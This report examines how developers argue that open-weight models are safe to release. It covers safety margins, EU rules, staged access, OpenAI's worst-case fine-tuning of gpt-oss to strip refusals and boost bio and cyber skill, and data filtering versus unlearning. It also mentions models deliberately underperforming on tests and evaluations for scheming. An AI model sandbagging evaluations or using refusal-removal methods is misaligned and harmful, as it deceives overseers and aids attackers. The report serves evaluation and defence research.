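A developer can repeat its tests on published weights too. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring agent benchmark leaderboards, GitHub, Reddit and new research papers for ways to make existing models more capable. But if a new test shows that a published model has crossed the threshold, the developer can only warn people.

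A warning has some value because software maintainers can hurry out patches and DNA synthesis companies can screen orders more strictly. Cloud companies could in principle look for customers who use unusual amounts of computing power to run the model, though Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use. But a public warning would also tell attackers which free model had become worth using, so a developer might have to warn defenders privately.

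Time affects some of the seven premises of the inability argument more than others. The proxy task and the human baselines can remain valid. On the day of the test, the elicitation may have been adequate for a stated attacker, and the tested versions may have covered everything that attacker could have built. But the test can't show that the claim will stay true, so the developer has to support that premise with a forecast. Once the weights are public, the developer can do little if the forecast is wrong.

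### How long a safety margin lasts

The invented model from earlier scored 45 after fine-tuning, on a test where 50 was the danger threshold. Suppose that 45 really was the best the relevant attacker could have reached on release day, and that methods published by other people then add 4 points every six months. The margin lasts

$$t = \frac{50-45}{4}\times 6 \text{ months} = 7.5 \text{ months}$$

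If the model is hosted and the developer repeats its tests every six months, the first repeat gives a score of 49. The developer then has six weeks to add safeguards or withdraw the model before it crosses the threshold at seven and a half months. If the developer tests only once a year, it finds out four and a half months after the crossing. A hosted model's margin therefore has to cover the time until the next test plus the time the developer needs to respond.

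A published model's margin has to cover the whole period in which somebody might want to misuse it. At the same rate, a claim meant to hold for three years needs a margin of 24 points, so the model would have to score below 26 at release. A score of 45 could be low enough for a hosted release with frequent tests and still be far too high for an open one.

The answer depends on the rate of improvement, which nobody knows in advance. The table shows how many months the margin lasts at three rates.

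| Best score at release | 2 points every six months | 4 points every six months | 8 points every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 40 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 26 | 72 | 36 | 18 |

Errors in the starting score matter just as much. If the testers missed two points that an attacker could have found on release day, only three points of margin remain, and they last four and a half months. The 100-task test described earlier had a margin of error of about ten points either way, which equals 15 months at the middle rate. The model might therefore stay under the threshold for almost two years, or it might already be over it.

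The calculation also assumes steady progress, but improvements often come in jumps. A single new inference method or training recipe could use up five points of margin in a day. Progress could also level off if the base model limits what tools can achieve. The formula is useful for comparing a margin with the period it has to cover, but it can't predict when the margin will run out.

### What could justify a margin

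A developer has to make the margin large enough to cover measurement error, anything its testers missed, and later improvements by other people. It could estimate measurement error from the number of tasks in the test, and what the testers missed from how much each extra week of elicitation was still improving results when they stopped. Later improvements are the hardest to estimate, because the evidence doesn't exist yet.

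The EU Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that a safety margin should reflect. A developer could gather evidence on this from older open models by comparing the best scores their test teams reached before release with what people can get from the same weights two years later. Suppose five models show gains of 6, 8, 9, 14 and 22 points. An allowance for later gains equal to the average, about 12 points, would have been too small for two of the five.

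Even the largest past gain may not be enough. If the new model is no different in kind from the earlier five, there is a one in six chance that its gain will exceed all of theirs. To reduce that chance to one in 20, the developer would need records for 19 earlier models. Few such records exist, because developers of open models have rarely published the results of serious attempts to modify those models. The estimate of one in six may also be too optimistic, since newer models tend to gain more from extra computing time than older ones did.

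Forecasting can help with the third allowance, but Goemans and colleagues write that it is currently "difficult to make forecasting load-bearing for frontier safety". They report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are investing in better forecasting methods. They recommend measuring the current gap between base models and their enhanced versions before predicting how it will grow. For tools and scaffolds, they suggest experiments to measure how much particular enhancements add.

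A forecast is most useful as a range. If a developer thinks the three rates in the table are equally likely, a model that scores 45 has a one in three chance of still being below the threshold after a year, and a model that scores 40 has a two in three chance. Neither chance is high enough for an open release that has to remain safe for years. These odds also leave out any method too new to follow an existing trend, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning models when it first appeared.

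Forecasting errors do less damage when a model is hosted, because the developer can use the forecast to decide when to test again and then correct it with the results. If the weights are published, the forecast has to be right from the start.

### Gathering evidence before the weights are public

A developer that is unsure about its forecast can delay releasing the weights and measure what outsiders achieve while it still controls the model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes starting with API access for a limited group, widening to monitored general access, and eventually publishing the weights. At each step, the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, described earlier, followed a similar path.

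Hosted fine-tuning gives users more access to a model than an ordinary API does, but less than open weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, which lets customers train models with their own data, loss functions and training loops. They can get more dangerous behaviour out of a model this way than through prompts alone, but the provider keeps the controls it would lose by publishing the weights.

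The fine-tuning stage is particularly informative for an inability argument because it tests whether the developer's own team was good enough. Suppose vetted researchers use the service on the invented model and raise its score from 45 to 48 in three months. The developer learns that its margin is shrinking by about one point a month and, at that rate, would be gone in two more months. It can then withhold the weights, having lost only the time it waited.

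Thinking Machines gives other reasons for vetted access. Defenders can find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the same model, and can fine-tune it to build protective tools. Safety researchers can study its internal workings. The company notes that researchers learned how easily people can remove refusals only by working directly with open weights, so never letting a model leave the provider's servers would also have drawbacks for safety.

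A trial period without incident is weaker evidence than a successful attempt to raise the score. Malicious users have good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights, and the service's safeguards may block the training an attacker would do later. A three-month trial also reveals little about methods invented three years later. The developer learns most if it pays skilled outsiders to work on the dangerous proxy tasks, with the safeguards off, and asks them to beat its own score.

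Waiting has drawbacks too. Each expansion of access for defenders also lets in people who might misuse the model, and Thinking Machines warns that slow stages could leave defenders preparing for an outdated model. But it argues that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. In the worked example, better defences would raise the danger threshold, which could lengthen the margin even as the score rises.

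The company does not specify what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, or what should stop the process. These are serious gaps, because a developer under commercial pressure could move through all the stages on schedule regardless of what it learned. The developer could guard against this by setting a maximum score for each stage in advance, and publishing the weights only if outsiders' scores have stayed well below the maximum.

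### What the EU Code requires

The Code gives computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples of what testers should adapt, and it requires them to match the way people are likely to use the model. But each developer writes its own risk scenarios, which determine the attackers its testers have to match. A developer that describes only novices can meet the requirement with a modest team. The Code also states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That may be enough to match a lone amateur, but an attacker can spend years on published weights.

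Testers must use methods that are at least "state of the art". The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art, and argues that the wider expert community should work this out through a continuing process. The UK's AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks".

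Signatories also have to include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, safeguards that people get around, and capability gains after the assessment. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but it has no minimum size or duration. Under one provision, a developer that can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable must take measures to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds. A developer that expected the invented model to cross the threshold in seven and a half months would have trouble justifying open release under that wording, unless it argued that this was not "soon".

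Before release, signatories must tell the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. They must update this report if further training, new tools or more computing time materially change what the model can do. The wording doesn't limit this to changes the developer makes. For its most capable models, a developer must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities haven't changed.

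If the risks become unacceptable, the Code's remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls, began on 2 August 2026. A recall can end access to a hosted model, but it can't remove copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. For an open developer, the Code's most useful remedy is staged access, which applies before the weights are released. The Code lists it as an example of a safety measure and says it can include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially".

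These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify a model after release. Riegler and colleagues explain that under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a modifier takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than roughly a third of the original training compute. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied typically needed less than 1%, and adding a scaffold requires no training compute. A small team could therefore make an open model far more dangerous without this rule requiring it to assess the result.

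Riegler and colleagues accept that this is a good argument for restricting access, since a provider can't put an upper bound on what others will get from a model. They still think providers should publish capability results as lower bounds, disclose how they elicited them, keep monitoring any model they host, and finish their elicitation tests before an open release. They also want independent testers to have the resources to do what providers can't. Disclosing the testers' budget and methods would be especially useful, because outsiders could then judge which attackers the test team could plausibly stand in for.

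### What companies have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its danger thresholds partly by the attacker's skill. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices (people with a basic technical background in the subject) create known threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. The higher "Critical" level applies to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI also states the inability argument plainly, writing that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy, and that it would soon have to rely on safeguards instead.

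OpenAI says that if a model underperforms on purpose, it will either find an elicitation method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on the model's real capability. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by AI Lab Watch, also treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned before release as a determined attacker might.

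OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, repeats the lower-bound principle and adds "appropriate safety margins". For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when the company was "unable to rule out" that they had. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but whether a developer can rule something out depends on the attacker it has in mind. The framework's risk tiers mention novices, experts and small organisations, but don't specify a budget for any of them or how long the margin should last.

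In August 2026, OpenAI applied the rule to Astra, a very capable model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had given up the inability argument at that level without direct proof that the model was dangerous. If a model has a Critical cyber capability, the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

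OpenAI also uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In describing how it complies, OpenAI treats later scaffolds and elicitation methods as a source of uncertainty, but it doesn't set a separate elicitation standard for models that other people have modified.

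The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the testing practice of eight developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, with the Code's standard. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some results for whether the model succeeded at least once in five attempts. Five attempts may be too few, because a model with the 3% success rate in the earlier example has only a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, compared with 95% in 100.

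### When a thief has the weights

A developer that keeps its weights private may test only against people who misuse its service, but someone able to steal the weights is likely to have far more money and skill. The EU Code requires signatories to name the attackers that their security should keep out, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others they expect. Attackers missing from that list are the most likely to steal the weights. If a developer's security would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, an inability argument about theft has to hold against the intelligence service.

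The 100 contractors are a poor substitute for that attacker, which may have weapons experts, classified data and large computing clusters. If the developer's own government can't match the attacker in testing either, no test can support a claim of inability, and the developer has to rely on preventing the theft.

The Code's security duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They don't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. For other models, theft removes the warning signs that repeated tests depend on. A thief can keep the weights private, so the developer may never see which tools or data the thief adds. The theft may also happen before the developer has finished its own tests. If the thief later posts the weights online, lone attackers and the whole research community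 can work on them too, without the staged access that a planned open release could have included.

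## Worst-case fine-tuning tests before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune a private copy to be as dangerous as possible, as it expects an attacker to do, and use that copy's test scores to decide whether to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports the results and calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The paper notes that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts.

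### The attacker OpenAI imitated

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data on harmful tasks and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can train gpt-oss much further but lacks the expertise and computing power to build an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played the attacker using the company's best training methods, which made them a strong stand-in for the worst case, at least in training skill.

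The computing budget is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The estimate leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries, but it suggests that the imagined attacker differs from OpenAI more in know-how than in computing power.

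The researchers used two kinds of training. In anti-refusal training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% and largely preserved scores on general benchmarks. In domain training, they then tried to make the model as skilled as possible, using biology questions and web research in one version and capture-the-flag exercises in another. OpenAI also tracks the risk that a model will speed up AI research, but the team didn't fine-tune for it because they judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that area and expected further training to make little difference.

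OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, its own closed model. It had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in both biology and cybersecurity. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them.

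### Biology results

The table shows how the fine-tuned model compared with human experts on OpenAI's main biology tests.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
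| ProtocolQA | Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the consensus | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the baseline |

The biggest change was on the free-response questions. The released model had scored 0.0 on these because it refused to answer, so that score gave no information about what it knew. Once the researchers got past the refusals of the three rival open models, those models scored about the same as the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

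OpenAI ran four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues also tried sampling many answers and taking the most common one, which had helped other models in mathematics. This didn't improve the score on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the only biology test for which they report the result.

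The case for inability in biology depended on troubleshooting. On a virology test described in the model card, all the models beat the average human baseline of 40%. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, points out that o3 had already exceeded expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

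A model's weakness in troubleshooting gives some protection against novices, who would struggle to work out why an experiment had failed. It gives much less protection against someone with laboratory experience who needs the model only for planning or specialist knowledge. The measurement is also imprecise, because OpenAI used 52 questions to compare models with experts on TroubleshootingBench. A score near the 36.4% baseline would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

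### Cybersecurity results

For the cyber version, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high school, college and unclassified levels, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. According to the model card, the fine-tuned model was three percentage points below o3.

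The harder tests were five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to chain several steps to reach a goal. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with them. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test. If the attempts are independent, 30 failures on one scenario are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, a model would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in another 12 attempts. The results show that the model was unreliable, but 30 trials are too few to show that it would almost never succeed.

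The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions and a scaffold that let gpt-oss choose among several next actions. Neither added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

They then estimated what persistence alone could achieve. If someone can retry each challenge $k$ times, the share solved at least once should follow a curve such as

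$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate on a single attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that fail in the same way. When attempts are independent, $\alpha$ is 1. When it is 0.5, 367 attempts are worth only about 19 independent ones. After fitting the curve to their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

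This extrapolation is rough, and the researchers themselves call it naive. The model card reports 16 attempts per challenge. If the curve is based on those attempts, the estimate extends about 23 times beyond the data, and a small error in $\alpha$ would change it greatly. The estimate also averages over challenges that may differ widely, including some the model could never solve.

Wallace and colleagues consider 367 attempts feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines, but likely to deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden on a live system. For the offline attacker, the estimate is closer to a measure of the effort required than to evidence of inability.

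### Why fine-tuning helped more in biology

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and web browsing. Neither helped much on the cyber tests. The released model never refused those tests, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

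Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) later included the released gpt-oss-120b among its comparison models. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, Meta observed several "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss gave general advice instead of carrying out the steps. The model solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Meta thinks the soft refusals may have contributed. Testers who count only outright refusals would miss them. Soft refusals probably don't explain OpenAI's low cyber scores, though, because OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse, and it did no better than o3.

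Most of the model's failures on cyber tasks came from its general weaknesses as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, misread tool limits, ignored hints and gave up too early on approaches that were working. It had already received extensive training in general agent skills before the study, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on a few hundred security challenges added little.

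That explanation makes the result less reassuring for the longer term, because a better scaffold could track time, record what the model had tried and send it back to a promising approach, without teaching it anything about security. The experiment found little improvement from one kind of training, which doesn't establish that the model was near its limit on cyber tasks.

### What the test team left out

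Wallace and colleagues acknowledge three reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data was small and patchy, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, although earlier studies had improved performance by having an agent delegate parts of a task to other agents. They also didn't pretrain the model further, as someone with specialist documents could, so they didn't measure what it might gain from the documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

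OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the security researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before release. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. The changes included more training data on debugging protocols, a new protocol test that models couldn't have seen in training, and separate reporting of failures caused by refusals. OpenAI declined to apply one of the stronger scaffolding methods to all its tests because it expected little further gain.

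The review was useful but narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved its account before publication, and its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. At first the reviewers saw transcripts from a fine-tuned version of a different model, o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking their advice into account. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

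METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for classing a model as High. It asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model fell below certain baselines, but not how far it was from the High threshold.

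### Which premises the study supports

The inability argument set out earlier needs seven premises, and the gpt-oss study bears mostly on two of them.

| Premise | Support from the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|
| The risk models are complete | None, since the team fine-tuned for only two domains |
| Failing the proxy implies failing the real task | Limited: most tests are harmless stand-ins for important steps |
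| The threshold is right | Little, because OpenAI did not publish its criteria |
| Elicitation was adequate | Strong for further training by a skilled team in biology, weaker in cyber |
| The tested versions cover those others will make | Partial: it covers refusal removal and further training, but not added pretraining or elaborate scaffolds |
| The claim stays true | None beyond the methods available in August 2025 |
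| The developer can act if the claim is wrong | None, because the weights are public |

The evidence therefore suggests that in August 2025, a skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget, using reinforcement learning and simple tools, would probably not have made gpt-oss-120b much more capable than o3 in biology. The conclusion for cybersecurity is similar but less certain, because the training set was small and better scaffolds might reduce the kind of failures observed.

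A worst-case fine-tuning test is still much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it specifies the attacker's budget and methods, which other people can examine and dispute. It also separates the person who modifies a model from the person who uses it. OpenAI's High level in biology is about helping novices, but the test assumes that an expert does the training. This is the right combination for an open model, because an expert can publish a modified version for novices to download.

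The study doesn't cover modifiers with more resources, who needn't be malicious. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes its weights for others to build on. The start-up might want only a better research assistant, but an attacker could download the weights and start from a much higher level of ability. OpenAI told METR's reviewers to assess a narrower threat, so the study doesn't establish an upper limit on the abilities of a model such a company could produce.

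The model card is also inconsistent about whether its scores are upper or lower bounds. It describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but says the cyber results are probably lower bounds because better scaffolds could raise them substantially. The biology results are probably lower bounds too, except for attackers whose data, tools and training OpenAI's team could match.

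The comparison with o3 is also a problem because OpenAI judged o3 to be below High when it planned to keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open models. OpenAI's fine-tuning accounted for one reason for this, that modification can add abilities, but not for the loss of monitoring and account bans. A model about as capable as o3 could be acceptable behind an API but too risky to publish, depending on how far below the threshold o3 was.

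### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

The company Thinking Machines released two open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Inkling-Small (276 billion), in July 2026, almost a year after gpt-oss. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study meant to reveal worst-case capabilities.

The internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities, as well as general misuse and harmful content in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI was asked to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cyber, the misuse risks that matter most for an inability argument.

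Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and then ran its dual-use tests on them. It found that the fine-tuned models gave no new help with weapons or cyber tasks and still scored comparably to existing open models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those existing models already posed, a claim more about added risk than about inability.

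This training resembles OpenAI's anti-refusal stage, but Thinking Machines does not describe a second stage like OpenAI's, in which testers try to teach the model biology or hacking. The test should reveal any ability that refusals were hiding. It could miss a latent ability that needs a few good demonstrations to appear, or one that an attacker might add with domain training. The study therefore supports the premises about elicitation and tested versions only for people who remove refusals and do little else.

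That is a significant omission because customers can train the model for their own specialities through the company's Tinker service, and anyone can download the weights and train it. The company expects domain training to be one of the model's main uses.

The published data is limited. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores on about 20 tests of ordinary abilities such as reasoning, coding and factual knowledge. For safety, it reports results on two benchmarks. Inkling scores 78.0% on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts and 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get past refusals. There are no scores for dangerous capabilities in chemistry, biology or cyber, either for the released model or for the version that doesn't refuse.

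Readers can therefore check how well the safeguards worked on prompts, but not the inability claim, which the safety argument depends on once someone removes those safeguards. The company accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open model. It may have good reasons to withhold detailed weapons results, but it could publish the change in score after fine-tuning without revealing any questions or answers, as OpenAI largely did.

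Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same approach in almost the same words and also gives no dangerous-capability scores. The smaller model deserved a separate account because it is much easier to run. Its compressed version needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 600 for Inkling's, yet it scores slightly higher on some tests, including graduate-level science questions (89.5% against 87.2%) and software engineering (80.2% against 77.6%). If the two are about equally capable on a dangerous task, more people could use the smaller one to do it. Thinking Machines says it considered accessibility in its decision, but the model cards don't show how.

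### Developers that left fine-tuning out

Meta released Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, without a worst-case fine-tuning test. Meta says it omitted the test because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It calls malicious fine-tuning a valuable direction and says it plans to include it in future tests of open models. *CWM* (2025), the model's technical report, had already summarised the risk assessment and its conclusion that release was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risks from other open models.

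Meta did try to bring out what the released version could do. It tested several system prompts, reported the best results, and gave the model ten attempts at each agentic cyber challenge. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges, compared with 11 for gpt-oss-120b. Neither it nor the three models Meta compared it with fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta limited the tools to basic command and programming shells, and warned that the results might therefore understate the model's abilities.

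The assumption about the user is the weak point. It may be true of most people who would misuse the model, but an unskilled attacker can download a version that somebody else has fine-tuned. Meta's test was reasonable for the version it released, but it left out the modified versions that an open release makes likely. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a challenge without attempting it, and said this might be an effect of safety training. Testing a version trained not to refuse would have helped to settle whether it was.

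No general rule prevents a developer from making this choice. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, developers test safety privately against their own standards and have no obligation to publish the results. The article calls for testing how well a model resists removal of its refusals before an open release. Such tests would be useful, but they measure only how hard a safeguard is to remove. For an inability argument, the developer also needs to test what the model can do once the safeguard is removed.

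Tse and colleagues go further, calling worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Z.AI, one of the leading open developers, helped write that document and so has endorsed the practice. Tse and colleagues also say that developers should retest when they materially change a model's training data, training methods or available tools, instead of relying on an earlier assessment. Under that standard, OpenAI's result for gpt-oss-120b couldn't serve as evidence for a successor.

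Outsiders sometimes do the testing after release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. On cyber and biology tasks, the model was only a few months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, so an attacker would have had no refusals to remove.

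### Later results and an ageing comparison

Other researchers have since improved open models' cybersecurity skills more than OpenAI did. In *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026), a seven-person team raised the scores of three open-weight models on the CyberGym security benchmark by about 24% on average, using far more training data than OpenAI had. They used different models and a different test, so their result doesn't show that OpenAI underestimated gpt-oss. But it suggests that OpenAI's small training set was a serious limitation, and it shows that overcoming it doesn't take a large company.

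Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned open models on a stronger model's harmless answers and closed up to about 39% of the gap between the two on chemical-weapons tasks. This result is hard to compare with the gpt-oss results because OpenAI's biological and chemical tests were mainly about biology. But OpenAI used o3 to help prepare some of its training material in 2025, and an attacker today can use much stronger models to fine-tune the same gpt-oss weights.

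The comparison with o3 is also out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed all three models in that family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. A company releasing an open model near that level could no longer argue that its model was weaker than one already judged safe. It would have to show directly that its fine-tuned model was below High, or justify the release on grounds other than inability. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

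None of these results directly tests OpenAI's 2025 estimate. A direct test would require fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b again with newer methods and scoring it on the original tests. Outsiders can do this with public benchmarks such as Cybench, but OpenAI has not published its tacit-knowledge questions, so it would have to run that test itself or give others access. Those questions would be especially useful for a repeat test because models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

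## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A worst-case fine-tuning test measures how dangerous people could make a finished model. A developer can also act earlier, by trying to ensure that the model lacks the knowledge a dangerous task requires. If the model still lacked that knowledge however people later modified its weights, the developer would have the inability argument that an open release needs. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtered training data to justify releasing weights openly.

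### Why knowledge is easier to keep out than to take out

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. One leading method, RMU, trains the model until its internal activity on dangerous text resembles random noise, while preserving its activity on other text. Circuit breaking, also used in the password experiments described earlier, pushes the activity on dangerous text away from its original pattern. Tamper-resistant training adds simulated attacks so that the model learns to withstand later fine-tuning.

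*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied this last approach to weapons knowledge and to refusals, and presented it as the first method to withstand the attacks its researchers tried. Other teams then found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). More generally, attackers could undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer.

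The likely reason is that further training changes little of the knowledge stored in a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. An attacker only has to remove that wrapper to recover the knowledge. If the model was never trained on the information, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

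Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with unlearning. Their models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead. They filtered the training data in two ways, deleting either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them. Then they fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model filtered by token needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, an unlearning method. The model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much, so the advantage of filtering depends heavily on how thoroughly the developer does it.

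Their best-known figure is much larger and measures how much medical ability the filter kept out. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. An open-weight safety case depends on how hard that ability is to put back, and the factor of 13 is a better guide to that.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested filtering on knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the training data.

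The filter had up to two stages. The first searched for words on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the remaining documents and removed those it labeled as being about biological threats. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data, including many harmless ones.

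The researchers measured the effect with the biology questions from the WMDP multiple-choice test. Anyone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately and could not compare the options.

On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the circuit-broken models. The researchers saw no loss of ability on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

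The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added afterwards.

| Attack | Filtered model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text about biological threats | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
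| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | No change | Soon recovered the knowledge |
| Passage containing the answer placed in the prompt | Answered well | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning and the passage together | Answered well | Answered well |

The Wikipedia result is especially bad for circuit breaking because someone who fine-tuned such a model for an ordinary purpose could accidentally restore its dangerous knowledge, and an attacker would need no dangerous data.

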